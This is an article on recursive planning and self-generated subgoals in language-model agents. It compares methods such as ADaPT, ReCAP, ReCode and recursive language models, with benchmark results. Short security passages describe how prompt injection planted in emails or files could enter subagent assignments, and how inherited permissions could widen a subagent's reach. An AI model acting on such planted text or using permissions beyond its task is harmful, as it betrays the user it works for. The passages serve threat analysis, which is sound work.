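# Recursive planning in language-model agents and the security of self-generated subgoals

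## What a self-generated subgoal is

A self-generated subgoal is an intermediate goal that an AI agent writes for itself while working on a task a person gave it. For example, an agent asked for a report might decide that it must first collect the invoices, which nobody explicitly asked it to do. Agents built on large language models handle long tasks this way. When a subgoal is still too big to carry out directly, the agent splits it again, and it may hand some of the pieces to new copies of itself. This repeated splitting is called recursive planning. It lets agents take on longer tasks, but it also means that much of what they set out to do comes from text no person wrote or checked.

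### The agent and its loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions the model can call by writing out a request, such as to search a mailbox, run a program or send a message. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one turn of that loop, in which the agent passes its input to the model, the model produces an action, and the software runs the action and returns the result to the model as new information for the next turn.

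*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a series of functions. At each step the agent retrieves relevant context *c* from its memory and reasons to an intermediate result *r*. A planning function P then maps a high-level goal *g* to a plan of one or more actions: plan = P(*g*, *r*, *c*). The agent picks an action from the plan, runs it through a tool and stores the outcome. The formula does not require *g* to come from the user. "Recursive" here means only that the agent can use a subgoal from an earlier pass of planning as *g* and plan for it in the same way.

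At each step, a model can use only the text that fits in its context window, which is measured in tokens, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the window of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 272,000 tokens. Every tool result adds text to the window, and Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as it fills. One remedy is for the agent to start a subagent, a new instance of a model that pursues one subgoal and usually begins with an empty context. A subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, and the agent that started it sees only the summary.

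### Who writes the subgoal

A subgoal is an aim that an agent pursues because achieving it is predicted to help achieve a higher goal. The prediction can be wrong, so it matters who made it, and there are three possibilities.

The user may supply the subgoals. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives a sample request for reviewing a code change. The user lists six points to check, including security issues, bugs and maintainability, and asks for one agent per point. Codex then assigns work that the user has already divided.

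A developer may also fix the subgoals in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines workflows as systems in which predefined code determines what the model does next. In one of its examples, a model writes marketing copy and then translates it into another language. Every run has the same two subgoals, so the developer can inspect both before deployment.

In the remaining case, the agent writes the subgoal while it works. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains agents of this kind. The model can start child agents on subtasks, and it chooses how many subtasks there are and what each one contains. There is therefore no list of possible subgoals that anyone could review beforehand.

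Some subgoals don't fit the definitions neatly. Anthropic classes the orchestrator-workers pattern as a workflow. In this pattern, a central model breaks a task down and passes the pieces to other models. The developer fixes the arrangement, but the model writes new subtasks for each input. These subtasks count as self-generated because the wording of a subgoal matters more for security than the arrangement around it. Even a subgoal that the user dictated can reach a subagent in the agent's paraphrase. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent ordinarily sees none of the conversation with the user and works from a message in which the model summarises the task, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. An exception is the "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.

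### The supplier report as a plan tree

Suppose a user tells an agent with access to a company mailbox and file store: prepare the March supplier report and email it to the finance team. That request is the root goal. The agent replaces it with four subgoals and then splits the first of them into three:

- Prepare the March supplier report and email it to the finance team
  - Gather the invoices
    - Search the mailbox
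    - Open the attachments
    - Extract the amounts
  - Reconcile the totals
  - Draft the report
  - Send the report

Decomposition means replacing one goal with a set of subgoals that should achieve it together. This produces a plan tree, with the root goal at the top and each goal's subgoals beneath it. Depth is the number of decompositions between the root and a given subgoal. The root has depth 0, "gather the invoices" has depth 1, and "search the mailbox" has depth 2. The branching factor is the number of subgoals into which one goal splits, which here is four at the root and three under "gather the invoices". The planner writes subgoals and the executor carries them out, though a single model often does both jobs. Delegation means giving a subgoal to another agent, together with some authority to act on it.

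"Send the report" is the only subgoal the user asked for. The others are steps the agent decided were part of preparing a report. The user never mentioned the mailbox and may not know that the agent plans to open every attachment in it that looks like an invoice.

The tree also grows as the work goes on. *ReCAP* (2025), a recursive planning method, keeps splitting goals until each subgoal corresponds directly to an action the software can execute. "Search the mailbox" probably meets that test at once. "Reconcile the totals" may look like a single step until the agent finds that one supplier bills in euros and it needs an exchange rate and a place to get one. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) asks its planner for short plans, typically of three to five steps. If every goal splits into four, three rounds of decomposition produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 subgoals at the lowest level, all from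 one sentence by the user.

### Why published depths do not match

Researchers and companies count depth differently, so the same number can describe different amounts of recursion. Prasad and colleagues start at 1, so with a maximum depth of 1 their system tries the whole task and never decomposes it. Gandhi and colleagues start at 0, so a maximum depth of 2 gives three levels including the root. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation for the open-source agent program OpenClaw, also puts the main agent at 0. The last column of the table converts each setting to the number of levels it permits below the root.

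| System | Maximum depth | What the setting permits | Levels below the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADaPT, by Prasad and colleagues | 1 (lowest setting) | One attempt at the whole task, with no subgoals | 0 |
| Recursive language models, by Zhang and colleagues | 1 (usual setting) | Calls to plain models, which cannot make calls of their own | 1 |
| Codex, by OpenAI | 1 (default) | Subagents, but no subagents of subagents | 1 |
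| Long-document agents, by Gandhi and colleagues | 2 | Child agents and grandchild agents | 2 |
| Claude Code, by Anthropic | 3 (default) | Three layers of subagents below the main conversation | 3 |
| OpenClaw | 5 (default) | Five layers of subagents below the main agent | 5 |

A more awkward difference is what counts as a level. In *HaReCAP* (2026), an extension of ReCAP, each node of the tree is a task in ordinary language, while for Gandhi and colleagues each node is a running agent. If one agent carries out the whole supplier report, the plan tree has depth 2 and the agent tree has depth 0. If that agent passes the invoices to a subagent, the plan tree stays the same but the agent tree deepens to 1. Limiting the depth of nested agents therefore doesn't limit the depth of nested plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ordinarily withholds the tool for starting subagents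 at the depth limit, and the subagent at the bottom does the work itself. That subagent can still break its assignment into any number of steps.

"Depth" sometimes describes the problem instead of the agent. Gandhi and colleagues tested their agents in a crafting game whose hardest items take seven to nine levels of intermediate ingredients. They capped the agents' recursion depth at 6 during training and 12 during evaluation. A reader comparing papers has to check which kind of depth each number measures.

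### From means-ends analysis to AutoGPT

Programs have set their own subgoals since the early years of artificial intelligence. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) described the General Problem Solver, which they had created with J. C. Shaw in 1957. The program used means-ends analysis, comparing its current state with the goal and choosing an operation that would reduce a difference between them. If the operation did not yet apply, the program set a new subgoal of making it applicable and began the comparison again.

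The General Problem Solver generated its own subgoals, but only of types its designers had fixed. A trace on the teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the program rewriting one logical formula into another through numbered goals. Every goal in this part of the trace is to transform one expression into another, reduce a difference, or apply a rule. The program drops Goal 9 with the remark "No easier than Goal 6", a simple guard against pursuing subgoals that bring it no closer to a solution.

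Hierarchical task networks, which Prasad and colleagues trace to work by Erol and others in 1994, break complex problems into simpler tasks using knowledge that people supply, such as a hand-written library of plans. One entry might divide a delivery into loading, driving and unloading, and another might divide loading into smaller steps. This planning is already recursive, but its subgoals come from entries that a person wrote.

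Language models removed the need for the library. In 2023 two programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, drew wide attention by prompting a model to turn a user's objective into a list of tasks and revising the list as results came in. Su and colleagues place both on the third of five levels of autonomy, where agents coordinate several subtasks through external tools. Both programs ran a model in a loop, but nobody had trained the model for that use. By 2026 Gandhi and colleagues were training a model specifically to decide when to delegate and how to word the subtask, and the major coding agents shipped with subagents enabled by default.

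### What recursion asks of security

A subgoal written in ordinary language can express nearly anything, including things the user would have refused. Su and colleagues treat goal formation as a separate security dimension. In their comparison, older AI systems pursue a fixed objective, a language model without tools has only the intent defined by its prompt, and an agent generates goals that can drift. They classify these systems without measuring them, but the comparison does show how agents differ from the other two, since an agent forms part of its objective after the user has written the prompt.

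Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email attachment, and that the agent treats as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and content to process.

Recursion raises three questions about any plan tree.

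*Are the subgoals right?* Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, point out that one can usually check a final answer, but the subtasks an agent invents rarely come with a correct answer to check against. They add that solving a subtask does not show it was the right one to create. In the supplier example, the agent could complete every subgoal, searching the mailbox, opening each attachment and extracting each amount without a mistake, and still produce a wrong report because two suppliers upload their invoices to a web portal.

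An agent may write a subgoal in its own words but take the substance from a file. Provenance is the record of where a piece of text or a subgoal came from, and summaries and paraphrases tend to erase it. Anthropic warns that files and web pages a subagent has read can carry instructions aimed at the main conversation, so Claude Code labels a subagent's report as carrying no authority from the user. A subagent, however, treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction, so a planted sentence in such a message would look like part of the assignment.

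The scope of a subgoal is the set of actions and resources that its holder may use. Gathering invoices requires permission to read mail, and sending the report requires permission to send one message to one team. According to OpenAI, Codex subagents inherit the sandbox policy of the session that starts them, which limits what commands can access, unless someone configures a particular agent more tightly. If the supplier agent passed on all its permissions this way, the subagent that opens attachments from strangers could also send email in the company's name.

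## How language-model agents break a task into subgoals

Some agents write the whole plan before acting, which Qi and colleagues call proactive decomposition. Others use progressive decomposition, writing part of a plan, acting on it, and writing more after seeing the result. A person could read and approve a proactive plan before the agent acts. A progressive plan is not complete until the work is over, and its later subgoals depend on what the agent has read in the meantime.

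In early "plan-and-execute" agents, a planner wrote every step in advance and an executor carried them out in order. As Prasad and colleagues point out, such an agent fails the whole task if one step is too hard, because it cannot split that step further. The designs below all let the plan develop during the work, but they split goals at different moments.

### ADaPT: split after a failure

ADaPT, which Prasad and colleagues published in 2023, splits a task only after failing at it. A short recursive program, the controller, first gives the whole task to the executor, a model that acts step by step. The executor stops when it writes "task completed" or "task failed", or when it runs out of steps. If the attempt fails, the controller asks the planner for a short plan and runs itself on each item, so each item is also split only if the executor fails at it, up to a maximum depth.

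The planner also specifies whether all the items must succeed in order (AND) or only one must succeed (OR). OR suits a search. The supplier agent might look for an invoice in the mailbox OR on the supplier's web portal, opening the portal only if the invoice wasn't in the mailbox. Prasad and colleagues keep plans short because long ones depend on guesses. A ten-step plan for putting a clean mug on a desk is likely to go wrong if the planner doesn't know where the mug is.

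In three text simulations, ADaPT with GPT-3.5 completed 71.6% of household tasks (ALFWorld), 44% of shopping tasks (WebShop) and 52% of crafting tasks (TextCraft). ReAct, a standard agent that alternates reasoning with single actions and keeps no separate plan, completed 43.3%, 32% and 19%. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *ReCode*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran both methods with DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, and ADaPT earned an average of 33.4% of the available reward, against 66.4% for ReAct. They were testing a rival method and had adapted the prompts themselves, so the setup may not have suited ADaPT. Still, ADaPT's early advantage did not automatically carry over to better models.

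The design depends on the executor's judgment of whether it succeeded. If the executor writes "task completed" for a report that lacks two suppliers, the planner never runs. Prasad and colleagues found that these judgments closely matched the true outcomes in their simulations. The environment there returns text after each action, but a mailbox gives no such feedback about an invoice that never arrived.

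### SelfGoal: split what seems relevant

Some goals give an agent no clear failure to react to. For example, an agent told to make the most profit in an auction learns how well it did only at the end. *SELFGOAL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed for such goals. The agent treats subgoals as advice and never has to mark one as finished.

The tree starts with the user's goal alone, and each turn has three stages:

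1. **Search.** The model reads the current state and picks the most useful goals from the bottom of the tree.
2. **Act.** The software adds those goals to the prompt, and the model chooses an action.
3. **Decompose.** The model derives more specific subgoals from the selected goals, given what just happened. The software discards any whose wording is too similar to that of existing ones.

The tree stops growing after a set number of rounds without a new subgoal. In one test game, players could keep their tokens or contribute them to a shared pot. An early subgoal was to contribute strategically after assessing the other players. The agent later refined this into a rule to consider contributing less if the group's average had been rising.

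In simulated auctions, SelfGoal with GPT-3.5 reached a skill rating of 27.40, against 22.85 for ReAct and 22.10 for ADaPT. With GPT-4, it barely led the best alternative, 39.02 to 38.98. SelfGoal needed about five times as much computation as the baseline. A larger tree of subgoals did not always help. When Yang and colleagues loosened the similarity filter, the model tended to select several goals with the same meaning and miss other useful ones.

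### ReCAP: list everything, attempt one item, revise

*ReCAP* combines a full plan with constant revision. The model writes a complete list of subtasks for the current goal, but the agent attempts only the first. If that subtask is a primitive action, meaning one the software can execute directly, the software executes it. Otherwise the agent treats the subtask as a new goal and writes a list for it. In both cases the model then revises what remains of the original list. In simplified notation, the algorithm is:

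```
ReCAP(C):
    T, S ← plan(C)
    while S is not empty:
        if S[0] is a primitive action:
            O ← execute(S[0])
            C ← C + (T, S, S[0], O)
        else:
            C ← ReCAP(C + (T, S, S[0]))
        C ← C + (T, S[1:])
        T, S ← revise(C)
    return C
```

C is the context, the running text given to the model. T is the model's latest reasoning about the current goal, and S is its ordered list of subtasks. S[0] is the first subtask, S[1:] is the rest of the list, and O is the result of an action. The plus sign appends text to the context. "Plan" and "revise" both call the model, but with different prompts.

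Suppose the supplier agent runs this algorithm, and two suppliers have stopped attaching invoices to their emails. The table shows the agent going down two levels and back up.

| Step | What happens | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model lists four subtasks for the root goal: gather the invoices, reconcile the totals, draft the report, send the report | The rules, the first observation and the user's request, then the model's reasoning and list |
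| 2 | "Gather the invoices" is not a primitive action, so the agent recurses | A short prompt naming "gather the invoices" as the current task |
| 3 | The model lists three subtasks: search the mailbox, open the attachments, extract the amounts | The model's reasoning and list for this task |
| 4 | "Search the mailbox" is a primitive action, so the software executes it | The result: nine emails with invoices attached, and two with links to web portals |
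| 5 | The model revises the list: open the attachments, download two invoices from the portals, extract the amounts | The current task, the model's last reasoning about it and the two remaining subtasks, then the revised list |
| 6 | The agent works through the list, revising after each item, until the list is empty | The contents of eleven invoices, one of them in euros |
| 7 | The agent returns to the root goal, and the model revises its list: convert the euro amount, reconcile the totals, draft the report, send the report | The root goal, the model's last reasoning about it and the three remaining subtasks, then the revised list |

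The original plan did not mention portals. The model added that subtask at step 5 because of two emails, and so repaired an incomplete plan. The same step lets text from outside the company influence what the agent does next.

When a list of subtasks runs out, the software uses another prompt to have the model check whether the goal is complete, and the model can add more subtasks. When the model proposes an action that the software doesn't accept, the software returns the error with a prompt for a corrected list. Several prompts also include an instruction not to generate subtasks beyond the current task, but no separate program enforces it.

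### ReCode: a plan as unfinished code

ReCode, the method of Yu and colleagues, represents a plan as a program with missing parts. The software first turns the user's request into a call to a function that has no code yet. The model then writes the code, which can mix actions with calls to further functions that nobody has written. For the supplier report, the first expansion might look like this:

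```
invoices = gather_invoices("March")
totals = reconcile_totals(invoices)
report = draft_report(totals)
run("email the report to the finance team")
```

The software executes these lines in order. A line beginning with "run" is an action and takes effect immediately. When the software reaches "gather_invoices", a placeholder, it pauses and prompts the model to write that function. The new code may contain more placeholders, so the process repeats until only actions remain.

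ReCode splits a subgoal when execution reaches it. Unlike ReCAP, it has no step for revising the rest of the plan after each result. If the code crashes, the software sends the placeholder and the error message back to the model, which tries again. Code that runs without an error but gathers too few invoices does not trigger a retry.

### What a parent passes down and what returns

An agent also needs a rule for what the model sees while it works on a subgoal. The model can either keep the running record of the whole task, called a shared context, or start with only the information passed down from the parent goal, called a fresh context.

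*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits a problem into pieces, solves the pieces that are small enough, and merges the solutions. When the model splits a piece further, it sees only that piece's description and some general examples, with no record of the goals above it. Each description must therefore contain all the data and instructions needed for that piece.

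One subproblem can refer to another by label, so the agent solves P-1 before it follows an instruction to reverse the list from P-1. If the model writes the label incorrectly, a later call may receive the instruction to reverse a list without the list itself. The merging step can sometimes repair this, because the model's input at that step includes the parent problem, the subproblems and their solutions.

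The designs compare as follows:

| Design | When it splits a goal | What the model sees at a subgoal | What returns to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADaPT | After a failed attempt | A separate context for that subtask | Success or failure |
| SelfGoal | When the goal seems relevant to the current state | The current state and the selected goals | Nothing, since the goals serve as advice |
| ReCAP | When the first subtask is not a primitive action | The shared context | The whole exchange, within a size limit |
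| ReCode | When execution reaches a placeholder | The function's name and arguments, and the current variables | New or changed variables |
| Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies | When the model judges a problem too large to solve directly | The description of that problem | A solution to merge |

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also derive a condition for when splitting pays. Let φ_u be the probability that the model solves a problem directly, φ_d the probability that it splits the problem correctly, and φ_m the probability that it merges the solutions correctly. Splitting can beat a direct attempt only if

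φ_d × φ_m > φ_u.

Suppose a model solves a problem directly 60% of the time, splits it correctly 80% of the time and merges the results correctly 70% of the time. Even if the model solves every piece, splitting succeeds only 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), which is worse than solving the problem directly. For splitting to help, each piece must also be easier than the whole. This calculation leaves out repairs during merging, which can raise the success rate. In tests, Llama 3 70B had to join letters taken from a list of words. When given examples of the task, it did better without recursion on lists of up to 20 words and better with recursion on lists of 50 or more.

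Subagents also usually start with a fresh context, but systems differ in what subagents return and how. In *LCM* (2026), a system for managing an agent's context, the parent receives only the final answer. The subagents in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) return their work through shared files. The model that Gandhi and colleagues train chooses what type of output to request from each subagent.

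Because each subagent starts fresh, the parent must repeat the relevant information for it. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), this uses more tokens in total but makes the longest context shorter. Starting fresh also limits what a subagent can check. For example, if the parent tells a subagent to email the report to an attached list of addresses, the subagent cannot know that the user named only the finance team unless the parent included that part of the request.

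A shared context avoids this problem at first, but on a long task the early text ends up far behind the current step or is deleted. ReCAP typically keeps only the last 64 exchanges, plus a fixed opening prompt with rules and examples. It counters the loss by re-inserting the parent's plan. By step 7 of the supplier example, the agent has read eleven invoices since it last worked on the root goal. The software then places that goal, the model's reasoning about it and the remaining subtasks at the end of the context, just before the model writes its next plan.

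Re-insertion restores only one level at a time. The model gets back the plan for gathering invoices after step 4 but does not see the root goal again until step 7. In a deeper tree, an agent could complete many subtasks before the software shows it the user's goal again.

In one experiment on a single cooking recipe, ReCAP succeeded in 80% of runs. Success fell to 55% when the software re-inserted task names without the model's earlier reasoning. This shows that the reasoning helps, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the whole mechanism contributes because no variant removed re-insertion entirely.

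In *Spine*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to shorten a shared context without starting new agents. A single agent marks where each subtask begins and ends. When a subtask ends, the software replaces its details with the result but keeps the details of unfinished work. They compared this method with ordinary Codex and with a version of Codex that delegated every subtask to a subagent. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 software development milestones.

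| Agent | Milestones completed | Average input per model call | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 14 | 131,200 tokens | $681 |
| Codex with recursive subagents | 17 | 65,300 tokens | $1,750 |
| Codex with Spine | 19 | 72,300 tokens | $461 |

Subagents kept each call short, but the system made almost four times as many calls as Spine. Xiang and colleagues required the parent to delegate every subtask, even when it simply waited for the answer, so an agent that delegates selectively would probably make fewer calls. Their result still shows that an agent can get most of the benefit of short contexts without giving each subgoal to a new agent.

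### How ReCAP and ReCode performed

The main test of ReCAP used Robotouille, a kitchen simulator with long recipes. In its synchronous mode, each action finishes at once, and the shortest solutions take 10 to 57 steps. In its asynchronous mode, some actions take time, so the agent has to work on something else while food cooks, and solutions take 21 to 82 steps. Each agent got one attempt per task. The table gives success rates from this test and from a later one in *HaReCAP* with a newer model.

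| Benchmark | Model | ReCAP | ReAct | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotouille, synchronous | GPT-4o | 70% | 38% | 40% |
| Robotouille, asynchronous | GPT-4o | 53% | 24% | 14% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | GPT-4o | 91% | 84% | – |
| FEVER, fact-checking | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 63.5% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | GPT-4.1 | 44.8% | 39.6% | – |
| Robotouille, synchronous | Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 22% | – |
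| Robotouille, asynchronous | Qwen3.5-27B | 46% | 6% | – |

ReCAP gained most on long tasks and nothing on FEVER, where most claims need fewer than ten actions. ReAct's failures in Robotouille suggest why. When a lettuce occupied the cutting board, ReAct kept stacking an onion there and removing it. ReCAP returned to the parent goal, and the model added a step to move the lettuce.

ReCAP needed recursion to perform this well. On the single recipe mentioned earlier, limiting it to two levels reduced its success rate from 80% to zero. Three levels gave 10%, four gave 60% and five gave 70%. Running all 134 ALFWorld tasks cost $118.40 with ReCAP and $37.89 with ReAct, mostly because ReCAP produced more reasoning text and made extra calls to split tasks.

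Many of ReCAP's model calls only turn a subtask such as "pick up onion1 from board1" into the exact command that the simulator accepts. *HaReCAP* replaces these calls with fixed rules extracted from successful runs, and calls the model only when the rules do not identify a single permitted action. On tasks that both systems solved with Qwen3.5-27B, HaReCAP used 15% to 20% fewer tokens, and its overall success rates stayed close to ReCAP's. People can inspect the rules in advance, but the model still writes every subtask, because the rules cover only the final step from subtask to command.

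An earlier version of *ReCAP* reported that no model with 14 billion parameters or fewer completed a single Robotouille task with the method. In the 2026 *HaReCAP* tests, a model with nine billion parameters completed 32% of the synchronous tasks with ReCAP, so the earlier failures were due to the limits of small models at the time.

Yu and colleagues evaluated ReCode on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. With GPT-4o mini, ReCode earned 60.8% of the available reward on average. AdaPlanner, which writes a plan as code and edits it after feedback, earned 50.3%, and ReAct earned 47.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReCode earned 66.2% and ReAct earned 52.2%.

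With DeepSeek-V3.1, ReCode's lead over ReAct shrank, with average scores of 69.2% and 66.4%. ReCode scored far higher on WebShop (55.1% to 22.9%), but ReAct did clearly better on ScienceWorld (68.5% to 50.2% on familiar types of task). Turning a plan into code seems to suit some tasks much better than others. Yu and colleagues add that ReCode becomes unstable when a model strays from the required code format.

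ReCode cost about 0.19 cents per task with GPT-4o mini, roughly a fifth of ReAct's 0.90 cents. ReCAP cost three times as much as ReAct. Recursion alone therefore does not determine the price, much of which depends on how often the agent calls the model and how much text each call contains. In ScienceWorld, the reward peaked with a depth limit of eight levels and fell beyond that, probably because the agent was splitting tasks too finely.

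### ReCAP relies on the model's own judgement

*ReCAP* acknowledges that the language model makes every decision about splitting tasks, carrying them out and returning to the parent goal, with no external validation. The paper's earlier version warns that execution mistakes can therefore "propagate unchecked".

The software checks whether an action is permitted, but not whether it serves the user's goal. Robotouille supplies a list of valid actions at every step, and the agent cannot take any other. SWE-bench Verified had no such list, and any tool call that the environment accepted counted as valid. A company mailbox is more like SWE-bench, since it will accept any properly formed request to send an email.

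If the two suppliers with web portals had sent no emails, ReCAP would have had no result to prompt a revision. The model could reasonably answer yes when asked whether gathering was complete after nine invoices, and the algorithm never checks those invoices against a list of the company's suppliers.

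## What deeper recursion gains and costs

In ReCAP, a single agent does all the work and recursion only organises its plan. An agent can also pass a subgoal to a new copy of itself, which may start copies of its own. This keeps each context short, but it multiplies the model calls and the points at which an agent selects what to pass on. Researchers disagree about whether the extra levels are worth it.

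### The prompt as a variable

Zhang and colleagues designed recursive language models for prompts that are too long for a model to read well, or to read at all. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session. At first the model sees only the prompt's length, its opening characters and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code to search the prompt, cut it up and pass pieces to further model calls, known as sub-calls. In simplified form:

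```
RLM(prompt):
    session ← Python session containing the prompt and the function RLM
    history ← length and opening of the prompt
    repeat:
        code ← model(history)
        output ← run code in session
        history ← history + code + opening of output
        if session contains a final answer:
            return it
```

Suppose the supplier agent has to search three million tokens of email. The model could write a loop that passes each message to a sub-call, with an instruction to return the supplier and amount of any March invoice. The replies go into a Python list, and the model sees only what its code prints. Two lines of code can create thousands of subgoals this way, whereas an agent that starts subagents through ordinary tool calls has to write out each assignment.

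The maximum depth determines what a sub-call can do. At depth 0, the model has the Python session but no sub-calls. At depth 1, each sub-call goes to a plain model, which reads its piece and answers. At depth 2 or more, a sub-call can have its own Python session and make further calls.

The gains over a plain model can be large. The OOLONG benchmark gives the model a long list of questions, and the model must classify each one by type and compare the totals. GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the list directly and 56% as a recursive language model of depth 1. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on pairs of entries and the work grows with the square of the list's length, its score rose from 0.1% to 58%.

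### What theory proves about depth

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyzes what a model with a limited context can compute if it may call itself. A call pauses the current context and opens a fresh one containing only the subproblem. A return closes the fresh context and adds only its answer to the paused one. Only the active context has to fit in the model's window, because software can store the paused ones elsewhere.

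Let n be the length of the input and S(n) a context length at least as large as n. The main theorem is

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞).

The left side is the set of problems that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). RM is the set that recursive models can solve, given limits on the active context, the depth and the total number of tokens generated. O(·) means "up to a constant factor". A short context is therefore enough for an exponentially long computation, but the two infinity signs mean that the theorem does not limit depth or the total number of tokens.

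One of the proofs turns a step-by-step computation into a chain of recursive calls. To find what a memory cell contains after step 1,000,000, the model calls itself to find the relevant contents after step 999,999, and so on back to the input. Each context contains the input, a position in memory and a step number, which fits in 20 binary digits. But the chain can be a million levels deep, and many calls may repeat earlier work.

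The rows of this table differ in recursion depth. The last column assumes that the context grows polynomially with the input length n, such as n² or n³.

| Arrangement | What a context of length S can handle | With polynomial context |
|---|---|---|
| One context that only grows | Computations of at most roughly S² steps | P (polynomial time) |
| One context with summarising, or a fixed number of recursion levels | Computations that need memory of about S | PSPACE (polynomial memory) |
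| Unlimited recursion depth | Computations of up to 2^O(S) steps | EXPTIME (exponential time) |

Yang and colleagues also prove that more elaborate software, with several specialised agents and tools, cannot outdo plain calls and returns under the same limits on context and depth. This holds as long as the software's models and tools are not too powerful themselves.

These results have limited implications for current agents. An agent with any fixed cap on depth, such as the five levels that OpenClaw allows by default, belongs in the same row as one that summarises its context as it goes. The theorems also assume that the context window can hold the whole input, so they do not cover the very long prompts for which Zhang and colleagues built their system. And they show that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could carry out each step if it had suitable weights, but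 not that training produces such weights or that an existing model would choose a correct way to split a problem.

The same researchers tested the idea by training small models to reproduce an exact solver's search through positions in Go on a 4×4 board. When searches were longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% of them in full, compared with 5.6% for a model that kept one context and erased finished reasoning, and 1% for one that kept everything. On searches of ordinary length, the recursive model needed at most 54 tokens of active context, while the model that kept everything needed up to 16,356. Because the solver supplied the decomposition, the experiment shows that a model can learn to follow a good recursive plan, but not that it can devise one, as an agent working through a mailbox must.

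### Testing a second level without training

Zhang and colleagues ran their system at four depths with two models they had not trained for recursion. CodeQA has questions about large code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over 1,000 documents. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Benchmark | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
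| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

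On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored higher with each added level of recursion, and its average cost stayed below 40 cents a task at depths 1 to 3. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell by almost half at the second level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to frequent syntax errors in the model's code, which at greater depth also occur in the code its sub-calls write.

Qwen3-Coder also delegated far too much. Even after Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt, it made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls for a simple task on which GPT-5 made about ten. In one run, it assembled the right answer in a variable almost immediately, then redid the work several times and returned a wrong answer.

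In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), Wang repeated part of this work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Besides OOLONG, Wang used S-NIAH, in which the model has to find one fact planted in a long, irrelevant text. The scores are again percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
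| S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". In the logs, DeepSeek at depth 2 was asked to find "magic numbers" planted in a text and instead returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data. On an OOLONG question, it spent more than 12 minutes writing out and rechecking its labels. DeepSeek's average time on S-NIAH rose from 3.6 seconds for the plain model to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

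The evidence for a penalty at depth 2 is weaker than it appears in the table, because Wang ran only 20 tasks per condition, once each. DeepSeek's drop on OOLONG from 42.1% to 33.7% amounts to fewer than two tasks, and Kimi's drop from 60% to 55% amounts to one. DeepSeek's drop on S-NIAH is harder to attribute to chance because it totals six tasks, but half of it had already occurred at depth 1.

Plain DeepSeek's 0% score is also misleading. According to Wang's debugging notes, the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations where the benchmark required a fixed format. The rise to 42.1% therefore cannot count as a gain in reasoning. The OOLONG texts were at most 65,536 tokens long, and Kimi did best when it read them directly.

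A third study, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of sub-calls separately from that of the Python session. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder scored 20% by itself, 53.8% with the session and 59.8% with both, so most of the gain came from handling the prompt through code. GPT-5 scored higher without sub-calls than with them on CodeQA (65.2% against 59.5%) and BrowseComp-Plus (89.7% against 86%), but slightly lower on OOLONG.

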